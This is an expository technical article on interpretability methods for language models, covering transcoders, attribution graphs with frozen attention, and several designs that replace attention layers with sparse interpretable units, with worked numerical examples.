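# Replacing both attention and MLP layers with sparse interpretable units

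## Transcoders, attribution graphs and frozen attention

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behaviour. One of its main tools for large language models is the replacement model, a copy of the language model in which researchers have swapped some layers for sparse ones. A sparse layer has a very large number of units, but only a few are active on any given word, and people can often tell what an active unit stands for. Researchers can then trace an output back through these units and draw the result as a graph.

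Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one word to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each word separately. Standard circuit tracing replaces the MLPs with sparse units and keeps the original attention. Several groups have since tried to replace attention too, so that the whole computation passes through sparse units. Most of their systems build on the MLP-only method and use its terminology and scores.

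### Layers, heads and features

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), slightly simplified, one round of attention and MLP at one token is

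$$x_{mid} = x_{pre} + \sum_{h} attn_h, \qquad x_{next} = x_{mid} + MLP(x_{mid})$$

where the sum runs over the attention heads of that layer. Since layers only ever add, the stream at any depth is a plain sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers wrote.

An attention head has two parts. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines where the head looks. For a token at position q and a candidate source at position k, it computes a score

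$$s_{qk} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

up to a constant scaling. The softmax function then turns all the scores for position q into positive weights $A_{qk}$ that add up to 1, and these weights are the attention pattern. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies from the places it looks at:

$$out_q = \sum_{k \le q} A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

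*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either of the two streams when the other is held fixed. The pattern is not bilinear, because softmax normalizes the scores across positions, so each weight also depends on the scores at other positions. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which make the query and key transformations depend on position, so the score depends on position as well as the content of the two streams.

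Individual neurons are poor units for describing a model's computation because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons as a direction in activation space. Interpretability researchers therefore train auxiliary networks to find those directions. In this literature, a feature is a learned direction with a scalar activation that is zero on most tokens.

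The simplest such network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation vector x, computes feature activations $z = ReLU(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, and rebuilds x as $W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features. The dictionary of features is much wider than x, often by a factor of 32 or more, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source library for building attribution graphs. The average number of features active on a token is called the L0.

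A transcoder has the same formula and a different target: from an MLP's input it predicts that MLP's output. The loss that Dunefsky and colleagues minimise is

$$\lVert MLP(x) - TC(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and λ sets how heavily active features count against it. The change of target makes a large difference to circuit analysis. An SAE describes the state of the network at one place, and to learn how a feature before an MLP produces a feature after it, one still has to work through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder stands in for the MLP itself. At a single token, the contribution of feature i to a later feature j, leaving aside routes through attention, becomes

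$$z_i \, (f_{dec,i} \cdot f_{enc,j})$$

where $f_{dec,i}$ is the vector that feature i writes and $f_{enc,j}$ the vector that feature j reads with. The dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every text. Only $z_i$ varies. The gain seems to cost little in readability. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from the model Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, and found 41 and 38 of them interpretable.

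A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) goes a step further. Its features read the stream at one layer and have a separate decoder for the MLP of that layer and of every later one, so the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is a sum over all layers up to ℓ:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

with $a^{\ell'}$ the feature activations at layer ℓ'. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the paper from the AI company Anthropic that set the pattern for later work, trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, 30 million features gave an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

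### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at its next token on one prompt. The first step in building one is to replace every MLP with its transcoder reconstruction. The resulting replacement model can run by itself, with the original attention layers working as usual on the transcoders' outputs. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. They measured this on text where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. This excludes the easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Per-layer transcoders (one ordinary transcoder for each MLP) with the same total number of features matched the original model less often.

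A model that picks a different token half the time is a weak basis for explaining the original, so the next step ties it to the original on the prompt under study. The researcher runs the original model on that prompt and records the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction at every layer and position. The researcher also records all attention patterns and the denominators the model uses to rescale the residual stream before each layer. The local replacement model adds the recorded differences back as constants and holds the attention patterns and denominators fixed. By construction, its activations and outputs match the original's exactly, but only on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

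Freezing the attention patterns makes the graph's edges linear. With $A_{qk}$ fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum of source vectors passed through a fixed matrix. Suppose a feature has activation 4 on an earlier token, the head puts weight 0.5 on that token, and the OV matrix turns the feature's decoder vector into one whose dot product with the target's encoder vector is 0.3. The feature then contributes 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the target, and doubling its activation doubles the contribution. In the unfrozen model, the feature could also change the 0.5 through the score and the softmax, which would shift the weights on other positions. Its effect would then depend on every other active feature, so no single number could describe the edge.

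In general, the edge from feature s to feature t is the source's activation times a weight,

$$e_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (f_{dec,s}^{\,\ell})^\top J_{\ell}\; f_{enc,t}$$

where $J_\ell$ adds up every route from the source's position at layer ℓ to the target's position. A route that stays in the residual stream multiplies the signal by 1, and a route through a head multiplies it by that head's $A_{qk}W_{OV}$. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe how the software does this: it cuts the gradient at every frozen quantity and at the transcoder activations, then runs one backward pass from each target, which yields all of that target's incoming edges together. Apart from constant biases, the incoming edges sum exactly to the feature's value before its activation function.

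The nodes of the finished graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the output logits (the model's raw scores for candidate next tokens) and the errors. An error node represents what the transcoders failed to reconstruct at one layer and position. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any trace that reaches it stops there. When Haiku refused one scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

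Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so pruning comes last. The algorithm takes absolute edge weights and rescales them so that the inputs of each node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix M. Then

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the strength of all paths between each pair of nodes, and the rows for the output logits give every node's total influence on the answer. By default the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total, and after that the edges that account for 98% of what remains. Typically this cuts the nodes by a factor of about 10 and the edges by about 500. On one acronym prompt the default left 55 nodes, against 236 at a threshold of 95%.

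The threshold fixes a share of influence, so the number of nodes can vary. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same approach to an image-generating diffusion model. Its graphs for features in the model's text stream started out smaller than those for the image stream, but kept a median of 493 nodes after pruning, compared with 310 for the image stream. Influence in the text stream was spread more evenly, so it took more nodes to reach 80%.

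### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues grade a graph with two scores, and later papers on attention use both. The completeness score is the fraction of a node's incoming edges that come from features or embeddings rather than errors, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the output. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes the replacement score as the fraction of end-to-end paths from embeddings to logits "that proceed entirely through feature nodes", with each path weighted by its strength.

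The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score. In a toy case, if every node gets 80% of its input from features or embeddings and 20% from errors, completeness is 0.8 at any depth, but replacement falls by a fifth with each step back towards the prompt, reaching about 0.51 after three steps.

On an example prompt from the paper, a graph built with 10 million cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With 10 million per-layer features, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Individual nodes are about equally well explained in the two graphs, and the gap in replacement scores comes mostly from path length. On another example prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, which are close to the reported replacement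 scores. The match is partly luck, since the prompts differ, but CLTs also did better on average. Over the paper's set of 260 prompts, moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the largest methodological gain. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations that repeated the work on open models in 2025, also found that CLTs did better on GPT-2 with roughly matched parameter counts, though they judged per-layer transcoders "not dramatically worse".

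On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features, each passing the signal to the next. The CLT collapsed this chain into features at layer 1. The shorter path is easier to read, but if the original model does amplify the signal layer by layer, the CLT graph hides it.

Neither score tests whether the original model works the way the graph suggests, so the same team also switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts. They compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted and found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72. In a stricter test, they applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.8. The responses diverged considerably over further layers, more in size than in direction.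 Based on these results, I think the graphs predict nearby effects fairly well but distant effects poorly.

### What a frozen graph leaves out

One of the paper's examples shows the limits of the method. The prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. In the attribution graph, the answer comes from features on the "B" option, including one that fires on tokens following "(b)", and from features that promote saying "B". The graph shows that the model copied "B" from the list of options, but not why it attended to B rather than A or C. If Haiku had picked C, the graph would presumably have had the same shape, with C in place of B.

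The missing step is in the attention pattern. Some heads put more weight on the B option than on the others, and that weight entered the graph as a constant, like the 0.5 in the example above. When Ameisen and colleagues looked further by hand, they found three features that seem to fire on the correct option of a multiple-choice question, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role in the answer. They suspected that the heads use them to find the right option. The graph could not confirm it, since it has no edges for effects that run through the QK circuit. (Anthropic's later method of QK attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, was in part an attempt to fill this gap.)

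A graph can have perfect completeness and replacement scores and still omit the step that determined the answer, because a frozen attention pattern is neither a feature nor an error. The interventions can miss this step too, because the team held attention patterns at their original values while changing features.

### Three meanings of "complete"

*Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a page on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and graphs, presents a system for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B called "Complete Replacement Models". The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built the system and named it. Adding sparse units for attention makes a replacement more complete than transcoders alone, but "complete" can refer to three different properties, and a system may have one without the others.

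A replacement for attention can write its outputs as sums of sparse features. In an attribution graph with frozen attention patterns, attention has no nodes and appears only in the edges. When two transcoder features are many layers apart, a single edge combines every sequence of heads that could have carried the signal, and Kamath and colleagues note that the number of such sequences grows exponentially with the distance. Adding features at each attention layer splits these long paths into short ones that a reader can inspect. A replacement that does this can still take every attention pattern from the original model.

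Sparse units can also compute the attention pattern themselves, with their own query and key weights. Low-rank sparse attention, the method OpenMOSS uses, computes new patterns, each shared by a group of its many small heads. Anthropic's multi-token transcoders instead move features between positions by mixing the original heads' patterns. But even when the sparse units compute a new pattern, that computation is missing from the graph if the researcher freezes the pattern before drawing the edges. The World War II graph then has the same gap as before, and the researcher still needs something like QK attribution to fill it.

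The last claim is that the replacement runs by itself, without error terms, so each layer works on the imperfect output of the layers before it. The 50% figure is evidence for this in a model with its MLPs replaced and its attention intact. Replacing attention as well adds a second source of error at every layer, and those errors can make later layers attend to the wrong positions. Agreement on a prompt after the error terms are added back is not evidence for the claim, because the error terms guarantee that agreement.

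The replacement score also cannot substitute for a test of the free-running model. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, with all of them in place together and no error nodes, to bring the model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs' replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

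## Autoencoders on attention outputs combined with transcoders

The simplest way to give attention its own nodes in an attribution graph is to keep a transcoder for each MLP and train an SAE on the output of each attention layer. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) gave good reason to expect these SAEs to learn readable features. It found families of features, including ones for short-range context, long-range context and induction, which help the model repeat text from earlier in the prompt. It also used the features to distinguish induction heads that had seemed redundant, finding that some specialise in matching long stretches of earlier text and others short ones.

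Attention features suit attribution because each one is computed from the output of a single attention layer. Every edge into such a feature runs through that layer's heads, so a reader can see the layer where the information arrived and the position it came from.

### An exactly linear graph for GPT-2 Small

The OpenMOSS team built a system of this kind a year before Anthropic published its circuit-tracing paper. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transcoder for each MLP and an SAE for each attention output in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. Each transcoder and SAE had 24,576 features, 32 times the width of the residual stream.

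Their main claim is that on a given input, the paths through the OV circuits and transcoders form an exactly linear graph. The reasons are the same as for Anthropic's later graphs: transcoders stand in for the MLPs, and the attention patterns are frozen. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. So for any active feature u,

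$$a_u = \sum_{v \to u} k_{v,u}\, a_v$$

where $a_v$ is the activation of an upstream node and $k_{v,u}$ is fixed for that input. Inactive features pass nothing on. Earlier methods had to put a linear approximation in place of the MLP, for example by fixing which of its neurons were switched on.

The graph is exact only for a run with the transcoders in place and the attention patterns fixed at their values from that run. It does not predict the effect of a change large enough to switch on an inactive feature, which is why Ge and colleagues accept that indirect effects need not be linear.

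### Hierarchical attribution

The full graph has far too many nodes to read, so the next task is to pick out the ones that matter for a chosen output t. The attribution score of a node v is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to it:

$$attr_{v,t} = a_v \, \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v}$$

The standard procedure computes all the scores in one backward pass and then deletes every node below a threshold τ. Hierarchical attribution deletes nodes during the backward pass, working from the output back towards the prompt. When a node's score is below τ, the algorithm sets that node's gradient to zero, so the scores of upstream nodes don't include effects that pass through it.

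Suppose τ is 1 and a feature v contributes 0.6 to the output through w₁ and another 0.6 through w₂. The scores of w₁ and w₂ are 5 and 0.8. The standard procedure deletes w₂ but keeps v with a score of 1.2, although half of that score depends on the deleted w₂. Hierarchical attribution deletes w₂ first, which lowers the score of v to 0.6, and then deletes v too because its score is below τ.

Linearity also makes it possible to evaluate the result with little compute. Repeatedly replacing each active node by the sum of its inputs ends at the leaves of the graph, so the output equals the sum of the leaves' attribution scores. This also holds for a pruned graph, where the sum shows how much of the output the remaining nodes account for. The calculation avoids switching off parts of the model and running it again, which can mislead because other parts sometimes compensate for the missing one.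 Ge and colleagues compared the two procedures on 20 prompts at 30 thresholds, and hierarchical attribution consistently recovered more of the output for the same number of nodes.

This comparison shows that hierarchical attribution prunes the linear graph better, but it does not test whether the graph accurately describes GPT-2, because the score is computed from the graph itself. The procedure also removes all the error nodes first. Because τ is positive, the algorithm as published deletes every feature whose net effect on the output is negative.

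That last point matters because one of the paper's own examples depends on suppression. A feature in the layer-1 attention SAE fires on text inside square brackets. An opening-bracket feature promotes it and a closing-bracket feature suppresses it, mostly through a single head. On the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the promoting feature supplied about 104% of the activation at the first "1"s and 314% at the "3". An inner bracket has just closed before the "3", and the suppressing feature cancels most of the excess there. Ge and colleagues found this by inspecting direct contributions by hand. Hierarchical attribution would have kept the opening-bracket feature but discarded the closing-bracket feature.

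### Asking why a head looked there

Since the linear graph holds the attention patterns fixed, Ge and colleagues explain them in a separate step. They choose an attention link that matters in the graph and expand its score into pairs of features. Leaving out the error and bias terms and the constant scaling, the score is

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} z_{q,i}\, z_{k,j}\, \left(f_{dec,i}^\top\, W_{QK}\, f_{dec,j}\right)$$

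where i runs over the features at the query position and j over those at the key position. Each term states how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score.

Their worked example is the sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." GPT-2 splits "WebM" into "Web" and "M". At the second "Web", an attention feature promotes "M" as the next token. Tracing this feature back through the OV circuit leads to features on the first "M". The largest supplies 35% of the activation and the next seven another 33%, mostly through one induction head in layer 5. Like the World War II graph, this trace shows what the model copied but doesn't explain its attention pattern.

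The largest terms in the pair expansion pair a "Web" feature at the query position with a feature on the first "M" that means "the previous token was Web". The head therefore attends to the token that followed an earlier "Web" and copies it. Ge and colleagues then traced the "previous token was Web" feature mainly to a head in layer 2 that attends to the preceding token. That head's attention score came from layer-0 features that collect position information. Fully explaining one copied letter therefore took two rounds of tracing through the OV circuits and two expansions of attention scores.

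Features can also distinguish mechanisms that heads do not. GPT-2 predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", and also when the prompt begins "When John and Mary". The important heads are the same for both prompts, so a circuit diagram made of heads would look the same, but the features differ. When "Mary" comes after "and", the final heads find it through a feature for the second member of an "A and B" pair. When "Mary" comes first, they use a feature for a person or thing at the centre of the text.

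This adds many nodes. Summing the L0 figures in the paper's appendix over the 12 layers gives about 860 active transcoder features per token, plus about 990 active attention features. The attention SAEs also explain only 69% (layer 3) to 92% (layer 0) of the variance in their layer's output. Ge and colleagues report these figures layer by layer, so the figures don't show how well GPT-2 would predict text with all 24 substitutes in place.

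### Anthropic's trial with cross-layer transcoders

In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported that Anthropic had tried the same combination with CLTs in place of ordinary transcoders. They describe the work as preliminary, comparable to a lab-meeting talk, and give no measurements for this part. The SAEs behaved much as they expected from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs*. Most features were interpretable, including induction features and features for the next item in a sequence.

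The new nodes improved the graphs by identifying the layer and position of each attention step and by giving each step a feature that a reader could look up. Even so, the team found the addition only "moderately useful", and less so than they had hoped. The attention features often resembled features already in the CLT-only graph or were easy to guess from them.

I expect this wherever a head mostly copies. If a "Sally" feature on an early token leads to a "say Sally" feature on a later one, the attention feature between them is likely to mean something like "Sally, brought from earlier". This node confirms the route but adds little that a reader would not have assumed. The surprising part of such a prompt is usually which token the head copies from, and Jermyn and colleagues state that attention-output features do not help explain how attention patterns form.

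They also objected that different mixes of heads can produce the same attention-output feature on different prompts, and that the feature is visible only at the position the information moves to. They generally preferred multi-token transcoders, which they had built to replace attention and which show both where the information comes from and where it goes. Attention-output SAEs are easier to train, though, because they need activations from only one position at a time, not a whole text.

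### Weakly causal features

The team also tried a version in which attention features, like CLT features, can serve several layers. This was a problem because an attention layer's output at a position depends partly on other positions, so an encoder that reads only the residual stream at that position lacks some of the information it needs. MLPs don't have this problem because their output at a position depends only on the residual stream there.

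A transcoder that works on one position at a time cannot replace an attention layer, however many features it has, because the layer's output at a position also depends on earlier tokens. For example, two prompts of equal length might both end in the word "Aunt", one with "Aunt Sally" near the beginning and the other with "Aunt Mary". Before the first attention layer, the residual stream at the final "Aunt" is identical in both. After that layer it may differ, because the heads may have copied information from different names. If it does, no function of the earlier stream at that position can predict both outputs.

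Anthropic's solution was to have some features read from the attention output. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, had already described two kinds of feature. A strictly causal feature, such as a CLT feature, reads the residual stream before a layer and predicts what that layer and later ones write. A weakly causal feature reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones, so its input includes part of its target. They suggested pairing strictly causal features for the MLPs with weakly causal ones for attention, and the 2025 architecture uses weakly causal features for the reason given above.

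The cross-layer version gave a better trade-off between reconstruction error and number of active features than CLTs and plain attention SAEs, and somewhat simpler graphs. Jermyn and colleagues take this as evidence that models spread some attention features over several layers. Firmer support comes from a separate experiment, in which they trained one SAE on the value vectors of two attention layers together and compared it with two SAEs trained on those layers separately. The joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features for the same error.

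By July 2025 the team had switched to SAEs on the residual stream for its attribution graphs. Kamath and colleagues found that, with attention-output SAEs, errors accumulated in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the attributions. By layer 10 of such a graph, the stream is the sum of the embedding, ten attention outputs and ten MLP outputs, and each of those twenty outputs has its own reconstruction error. Residual-stream SAEs instead decompose the whole stream afresh at each layer, but using them meant giving up linear attribution through the MLPs, which was the main advantage of transcoders.

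The figures from GPT-2 Small fit this account. Ge and colleagues' SAE on the attention output of layer 3 explains 69% of the variance, while their SAE on the residual stream entering that layer explains 94% with fewer active features. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because they refer to different vectors.

### Training features to have few connections

Both designs so far train the features first and look for connections afterwards. The training doesn't limit the number of connections, and a typical feature is slightly sensitive to a great many upstream ones. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to train for sparse connections. Its replacement model has a CLT and an attention SAE at each layer and can run in two modes.

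In vanilla mode, every dictionary takes the original model's activations as input, as in ordinary SAE and CLT training. In sparsely-connected mode, each downstream dictionary takes the features of upstream dictionaries as input. The method multiplies each downstream encoder by each upstream decoder to get a matrix of virtual weights, $V^{ud} = W_{enc}^{d} W_{dec}^{u}$, which measure how strongly each upstream feature affects each downstream feature through the residual stream. For a downstream attention SAE, the product also includes each head's OV matrix, and the method copies the attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original model.

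The method then multiplies every matrix, entry by entry, with a mask M of zeros and ones. Leaving out biases and the attention factors, the activations in sparsely-connected mode are

$$\tilde{F}^{d} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u} \left(M^{ud} \odot V^{ud}\right) \tilde{F}^{u}\Big)$$

where σ is the dictionary's activation function. Training learns the masks, under a penalty on the number of ones. A connection is either present for all texts or absent for all texts. This is a stronger condition than a short list of edges on one prompt, and it has some advantages. Two features that never fire together can have a large virtual weight between them by accident, and the mask can remove it. A connection through which one feature keeps another switched off can survive, although an attribution graph of active features would never display it.

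Because this equation has no error terms, mistakes in early layers feed into later ones, even when every mask entry is 1. Training on this mode alone would probably be unstable, so each step runs both modes and rewards accurate reconstruction in each. A further loss term is meant to keep the sparse connections faithful to the original model's circuits, since the sparse model could otherwise reach the right activations by a different mechanism.

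The experiments used Pythia-70m, a six-layer model, with 4,096 features per dictionary and 200 million training tokens. Varying the mask penalty gave models with different numbers of connections. Reconstruction error fell as the median number of connections per feature rose, but it stayed high throughout, partly because the ordinary SAEs and CLTs were themselves poor. The error that remained after subtracting that of these ordinary dictionaries levelled off above zero, because errors compound through the layers even with full connectivity. Many features never fired, and more were dead in sparsely-connected mode than in vanilla mode.

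In the run with about 100 connections per feature, one feature that fires on capitalised words after "of" has 169 upstream connections, most of them to features that fire on "of" in different contexts. A person would describe the rule with a single "of" feature, but the dictionary had split that feature into many, and the mask had to keep a connection to each. The post's author expects clear gains in readability only below about 20 connections, and doubts that these results reveal more than the largest virtual weights of ordinary SAEs would. Nobody had checked that comparison when the post appeared. The connection count also excludes the direct, unmasked contribution that every feature receives from the original residual stream at the start of the model.

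*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a later LessWrong post, argues that CLTs have a separate problem, which is that the sparsity loss rewards them for skipping features in the middle layers. The shorter chain has fewer active features, so the loss favors it whether or not the original model takes the shortcut. If that is right, Anthropic's combination has the same problem, and masking would not fix it, because a mask can only choose among the features that the CLT has learned. Case studies to support the claim were still being added to the post.

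### The memory problem

Scale is the main practical obstacle to learned connections. With F features per dictionary and L layers, each pair of dictionaries needs a matrix with F² entries, and the number of pairs grows as L². Pythia-70m has around 60 pairs with about 17 million entries each, which makes about a billion mask entries for a model with 70 million parameters. Anthropic's 10-million-feature CLT had about 550,000 features in each of its 18 layers, so a single matrix between two layers would have about 300 billion entries.

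The masks are easier to shrink than the virtual weights. One could start training without them, then use feature co-occurrence to pick perhaps 1,000 candidate connections for each feature and store mask values only for those. The post's author later proposed a way to reduce the computation for the virtual weights too. Only K features per dictionary are active on any token, so it would be enough to compute the K² weights between active upstream and downstream features. With K at 100, that is 10,000 weights instead of 17 million.

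The active downstream features can't be identified until they have been computed. The version that needs less compute takes the list of active features from vanilla mode, which uses the original model's activations, so the original model has to run alongside its replacement. This also hides one kind of failure, since a feature that is off in vanilla mode can never come on by mistake. A compromise would take the 100 × K features with the largest vanilla inputs as candidates and use the sparse model to determine which of them are active. This could expose more mistakes, but the candidates would still depend on the original model.

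### Outputs without patterns

All of these designs are "complete" in the first sense, since they write attention outputs as sparse features with some reconstruction error, but not in the second, because none of them computes an attention pattern. An attention-output SAE is applied after the original heads have computed their patterns and combined information from the source positions. Ge and colleagues could explain some of those patterns by expanding the attention scores into pairs of features, but the patterns were still computed with GPT-2's own query and key weights.

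The third meaning requires the sparse units to run on their own outputs without error terms. Sparsely-connected mode comes closest. In its original form, it computes every feature from earlier features and the unmasked starting stream, and takes only the attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original model. But the original model computes those patterns on clean activations, so the replacement's own errors can never make a head attend to the wrong position. On the World War II question, such a model would receive the attention pattern focused on option B as an input, along with the prompt. To work without borrowed patterns, a sparse unit would have to read from other positions itself and compute how much weight to give each one.

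## Anthropic's attention replacement layer and multi-token transcoders

Anthropic's first attempt at replacing attention used units of this kind. *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of short research notes, described the idea alongside an early version of the transcoder. The attention version would predict an attention layer's output from the residual stream before that layer, using a very wide block of heads. The team did not yet know how best to make such a block sparse.

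### A wide layer of simple heads

By April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues had built and set aside an attention replacement layer with many more heads than the original attention layer. They trained it to produce the same output as the original layer from the same input. Each head has its own query and key weights, so it computes its own attention pattern, and each head counts as one feature.

Adding heads does not make them readable, because one head can still do several unrelated things. The training loss therefore includes a penalty that favours simple heads:

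$$\left[L_{nuc}(W_{QK})\; L_{nuc}(W_{OV})\right]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

The nuclear norm $L_{nuc}$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and penalising it pushes the matrix towards low rank. A rank-1 QK circuit responds to one direction at the query position and one at the key position, while a rank-1 OV circuit reads from one direction and writes to one direction.

The limits on β come from two behaviours that the penalty has to treat differently. One is the skip-trigram, a rule such as "if the current word is 'in' and 'keep' came earlier, predict 'mind'". Suppose the original layer implements ten independent skip-trigrams, all of strength 1. A single head handling all ten has a nuclear norm of 10 in each circuit, so its penalty is $100^{\beta}$, or about 32 when β is 0.75. Ten separate rank-1 heads have a penalty of 1 each, or 10 in total. Splitting gives a lower penalty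 whenever β is above 1/2, so each rule gets its own head.

The other behaviour is induction, where a head matches an earlier stretch of text and copies what came next. Suppose the head matches on ten directions and copies ten. As a single head, its penalty is again about 32. Any content can follow any match, so splitting the head by what it matches gives ten heads that each still require the full OV circuit. Their total penalty is $10 \times 10^{0.75}$, or about 56. Splitting it fully into rank-1 heads takes 100 heads, with a total penalty of 100. The single head has the lowest penalty whenever β is below 1, so the penalty keeps induction in one head.

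Calculating nuclear norms during training takes a lot of compute. Jermyn and colleagues point out that penalising the squared entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately takes less, and has the same minima as penalising the nuclear norm of their product.

The trained layer did contain heads for specific skip-trigrams and heads that appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues think poor optimisation was the most likely cause. They struggled to run large numbers of heads efficiently, and they had many hyperparameters and loss functions to choose from but no clear metric for comparing them. They stopped for these practical reasons but still believed the approach could probably work. They published no reconstruction errors, so their attempt is weak evidence about how well a layer of simple heads can imitate a real one. OpenMOSS later had more success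 with low-rank sparse attention, which also gives its heads their own patterns.

### Multi-token transcoders

The team next tried simpler experiments that each addressed part of the problem. A multi-token transcoder (MTC) takes the attention patterns from the original model and learns what information moves along them.

An encoder like that of an SAE reads the residual stream at each source position k and computes an activation $z_{k,i}$ for every feature i. Each feature also has a head-loading vector, with one number $\lambda_{i,h}$ for each head h of the original layer. These numbers mix the heads' patterns into a pattern for that feature. The feature's activation moves along this mixed pattern, and a decoder writes the result at the destination position q:

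$$A^{(i)}_{qk} = \sum_h \lambda_{i,h}\, A^{h}_{qk}, \qquad out_q = \sum_i f_{dec,i} \sum_{k \le q} A^{(i)}_{qk}\, z_{k,i}$$

Suppose a feature has activation 4 on an earlier token and head loadings of 0.6 and 0.3 on two heads. If those heads put weights of 0.5 and 0.2 on that token, the mixed weight is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36, and the destination token receives an activation of 4 × 0.36 = 1.44. The loadings are the same for every text and can be negative.

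An MTC's heads can include an artificial one that attends only to the current token. With it, the MTC can also do what an MLP does, so one feature can both transform information and move it. When Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs to predict the whole residual stream after a layer, many features used only this artificial head. Far fewer features stayed on the current token when they trained MTCs to predict the attention output alone.

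The team trained MTCs with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, with each MTC covering one layer. Many features had clean attention patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. Another tracks sentiment that is about to be reversed, writing a positive value before the reversal and a negative value after it. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction, and several had nearly identical head loadings. In one common pattern, which is unexplained, a feature attends positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one.

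### Evidence that attention features use several heads

MTCs mix attention patterns because of a hypothesis called attention superposition. A model may need more attention behaviours than it has heads, so it might spread each behaviour over several heads, much as it spreads concepts over neurons. Anthropic had produced a toy example by inventing five sparse attention behaviours and training a matrix to combine them into two heads. The resulting geometry was much like that of concepts sharing neurons, although this tended not to happen when the OV circuits were dense.

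To look for attention superposition in a language model, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version of the MTC that ties each feature to a single attention head. At equal reconstruction error, this version usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features as the original. Its features also looked worse, and they attended much more often between tokens with no apparent relation. The team said these results moderately increased their belief in attention superposition.

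A feature that can use several heads can also do anything a one-head feature does, so some advantage was expected. The size of the advantage is good evidence that behaviours are spread across heads. It is weaker evidence for superposition, because heads can share a task while each remains interpretable. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found an example of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks, the model tracks the number of characters in the current line and represents this count as a curve in a few dimensions. Many heads each produce part of the curve, because no single head can produce all of it.

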